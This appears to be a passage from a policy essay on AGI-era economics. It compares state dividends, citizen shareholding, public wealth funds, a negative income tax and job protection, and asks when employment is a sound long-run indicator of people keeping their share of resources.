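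Redistribution can also make people dependent on the state. Kulveit and colleagues warn that when citizens live on government payments, the state gains economic power over them while they lose the power they had as taxpayers. Alaska's oil fund, which pays every resident a yearly dividend, shows that this can happen even in a democracy. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half, to $1,022, and in 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that the payment depends on the legislature's annual budget.

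Giving people their own shares avoids that problem, but people may sell them. Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies in 1992. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and a few businessmen ended up controlling some of the largest companies. A government could forbid sales, as Trammell and Ho note, but people would then have less control over what they own. Even people who keep their shares may lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of England's landowners, who began the Industrial Revolution rich and powerful but lost ground to entrepreneurs.

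In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would pay AI's gains directly to citizens, according to Claw Times. AI companies would provide part of the money. Byrne, a British member of parliament, wants a National AI Dividend Fund that would help build the machines and share the wealth they create.

Replacing wages with a fund that pays $12,000 a year to each of about 265 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion annually. If the fund could safely spend 4% of its value each year, it would need about $80 trillion, more than two and a half times the country's annual output. A fund that started with $1 trillion and reinvested everything would take 65 years to reach that size at a 7% return and 31 years at 15%. A smaller fund could still give citizens a voice as shareholders, but it would not support them if work disappeared in the next decade.

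Hall doubts that the public will accept a bargain designed by AI companies. He argues that the powerful have rarely handed down lasting social contracts, and that Franklin Roosevelt pursued the New Deal under pressure from strikes and from rivals with more radical plans. He sees an offer from the companies as a settlement proposed by one side before negotiations have begun, and he expects voters to demand much more. Alaska is a partial counterexample, because its voters approved the oil fund in 1976 without mass unrest and before oil began to flow through the new pipeline. But the state owned Alaska's oil, while AI companies belong to their shareholders.

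Economists at AI companies have tried to compare the options more systematically. Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, evaluate eleven policies for the DeepMind Institute. Google DeepMind, where both work, launched the institute as a platform for debate, and its essays don't represent Google's official view, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. Jacobs and Imas use four standards:

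- Agency: does the policy give people more control over their lives and strengthen democracy?
- Welfare: does it protect living standards and help people cope with shocks?
- Durability: would it still work if AI changed the economy much more, or much less, than expected?
- Feasibility: could a government actually introduce and run it?

They find some of the policies more feasible than others. Separating agency from welfare is especially useful here, because a policy can make people comfortable while leaving them as dependent as Kuwaitis are.

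A Google DeepMind research paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, uses an automated system of several agents to evaluate 24 policies. It recommends starting with a negative income tax, supported by targeted industrial policy, as the choice governments are least likely to regret. Suppose a government guarantees everyone $16,000 a year and withdraws 50 cents for each dollar they earn. Someone with no job gets the full $16,000. A translator whose pay has fallen to $12,000 gets $10,000, for a total of $22,000. Payments stop once earnings reach $32,000. The policy helps whether AI lowers wages or destroys jobs, and no one has to prove that AI was responsible. However, it gives people no ownership, and a later government could cut it.

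None of these tools will work if job losses arrive before the tools are ready. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) describes 26 tabletop exercises in which people from government, business and civil society responded to imaginary crises caused by AGI. In nearly every game, players warned that whole categories of workers could lose their jobs faster than existing safety nets could cope. The games are evidence of what informed people fear rather than of what will happen, but they support protecting some jobs temporarily while a government builds something better. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) similarly notes that economic theory favours steering a disruptive technology or introducing it in stages when the tools for redistribution are imperfect.

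### When employment belongs in a long-run measure

A long-run measure can account for all this by including the chance that people keep their share. Suppose the government pays everyone enough to stay above the sufficiency floor, but there is a 0.5% chance each year that the payments end permanently. The payments have a 61% chance of lasting a century. If wider ownership or stronger courts cut the annual risk to 0.1%, the chance of lasting a century rises to 90%.

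This could change how the five options compare. Tested release had a 97% chance of survival and closed occupations had 93%. Suppose that both leave enough resources for everyone, and that people have a 90% chance of keeping their share for thirty years under tested release. The chance that civilisation survives and people also keep their share is then about 87%. Closed occupations would match this if protecting jobs raised that 90% to 94%, so even a small effect of the kind the disempowerment argument describes would make the two policies equal on this measure. But if a wealth fund achieved the same increase under tested release, the combined chance would be about 91%, and people would have twice the resources they would have under closed occupations. The case for protecting jobs therefore depends on whether it secures people's share better than the alternatives do, which nobody has measured.

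Employment is a useful indicator of people's long-run resources and survival while most people live on wages, the government depends on taxes on those wages, and few households own much capital, as in the United States today. If the percentage of adults in work fell and stayed low for years, people would probably be less likely to keep their share of resources. A short recession, or the disappearance of one occupation whose workers find other jobs, would be very weak evidence about the long-run outcome.

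The employment rate is misleading when people stop working because they can afford to, or when the government keeps them in jobs that employers no longer need. In one hypothetical country, 60% of adults work, every household owns shares and the courts are independent. In another, 80% work in jobs that the law reserves for humans, and five AI companies pay most of the taxes. The second country has higher employment, but its people are in more danger of losing their share of the country's resources.

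Alex Imas, who studies the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment, so wages probably give an earlier warning. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour's and capital's, along with how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how far courts and security forces rely on AI. Governments could also track the share of their revenue that comes from wages and the share of households that own significant capital, both of which they can already estimate. AI companies hold much of the remaining data, and Hall thinks publishing it would be more useful than designing a social contract for everyone else.

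A government that uses employment in this way should not also treat the same jobs as a separate goal because of their political effects, since that would count one benefit twice. It could still give jobs extra weight for the standing and routine they provide. The two reasons can favor different jobs. A job as a guard in an automated prison provides pay and routine, but a soldier who can refuse an order may do more to protect everyone else's share than thousands of workers whose jobs exist only on paper.
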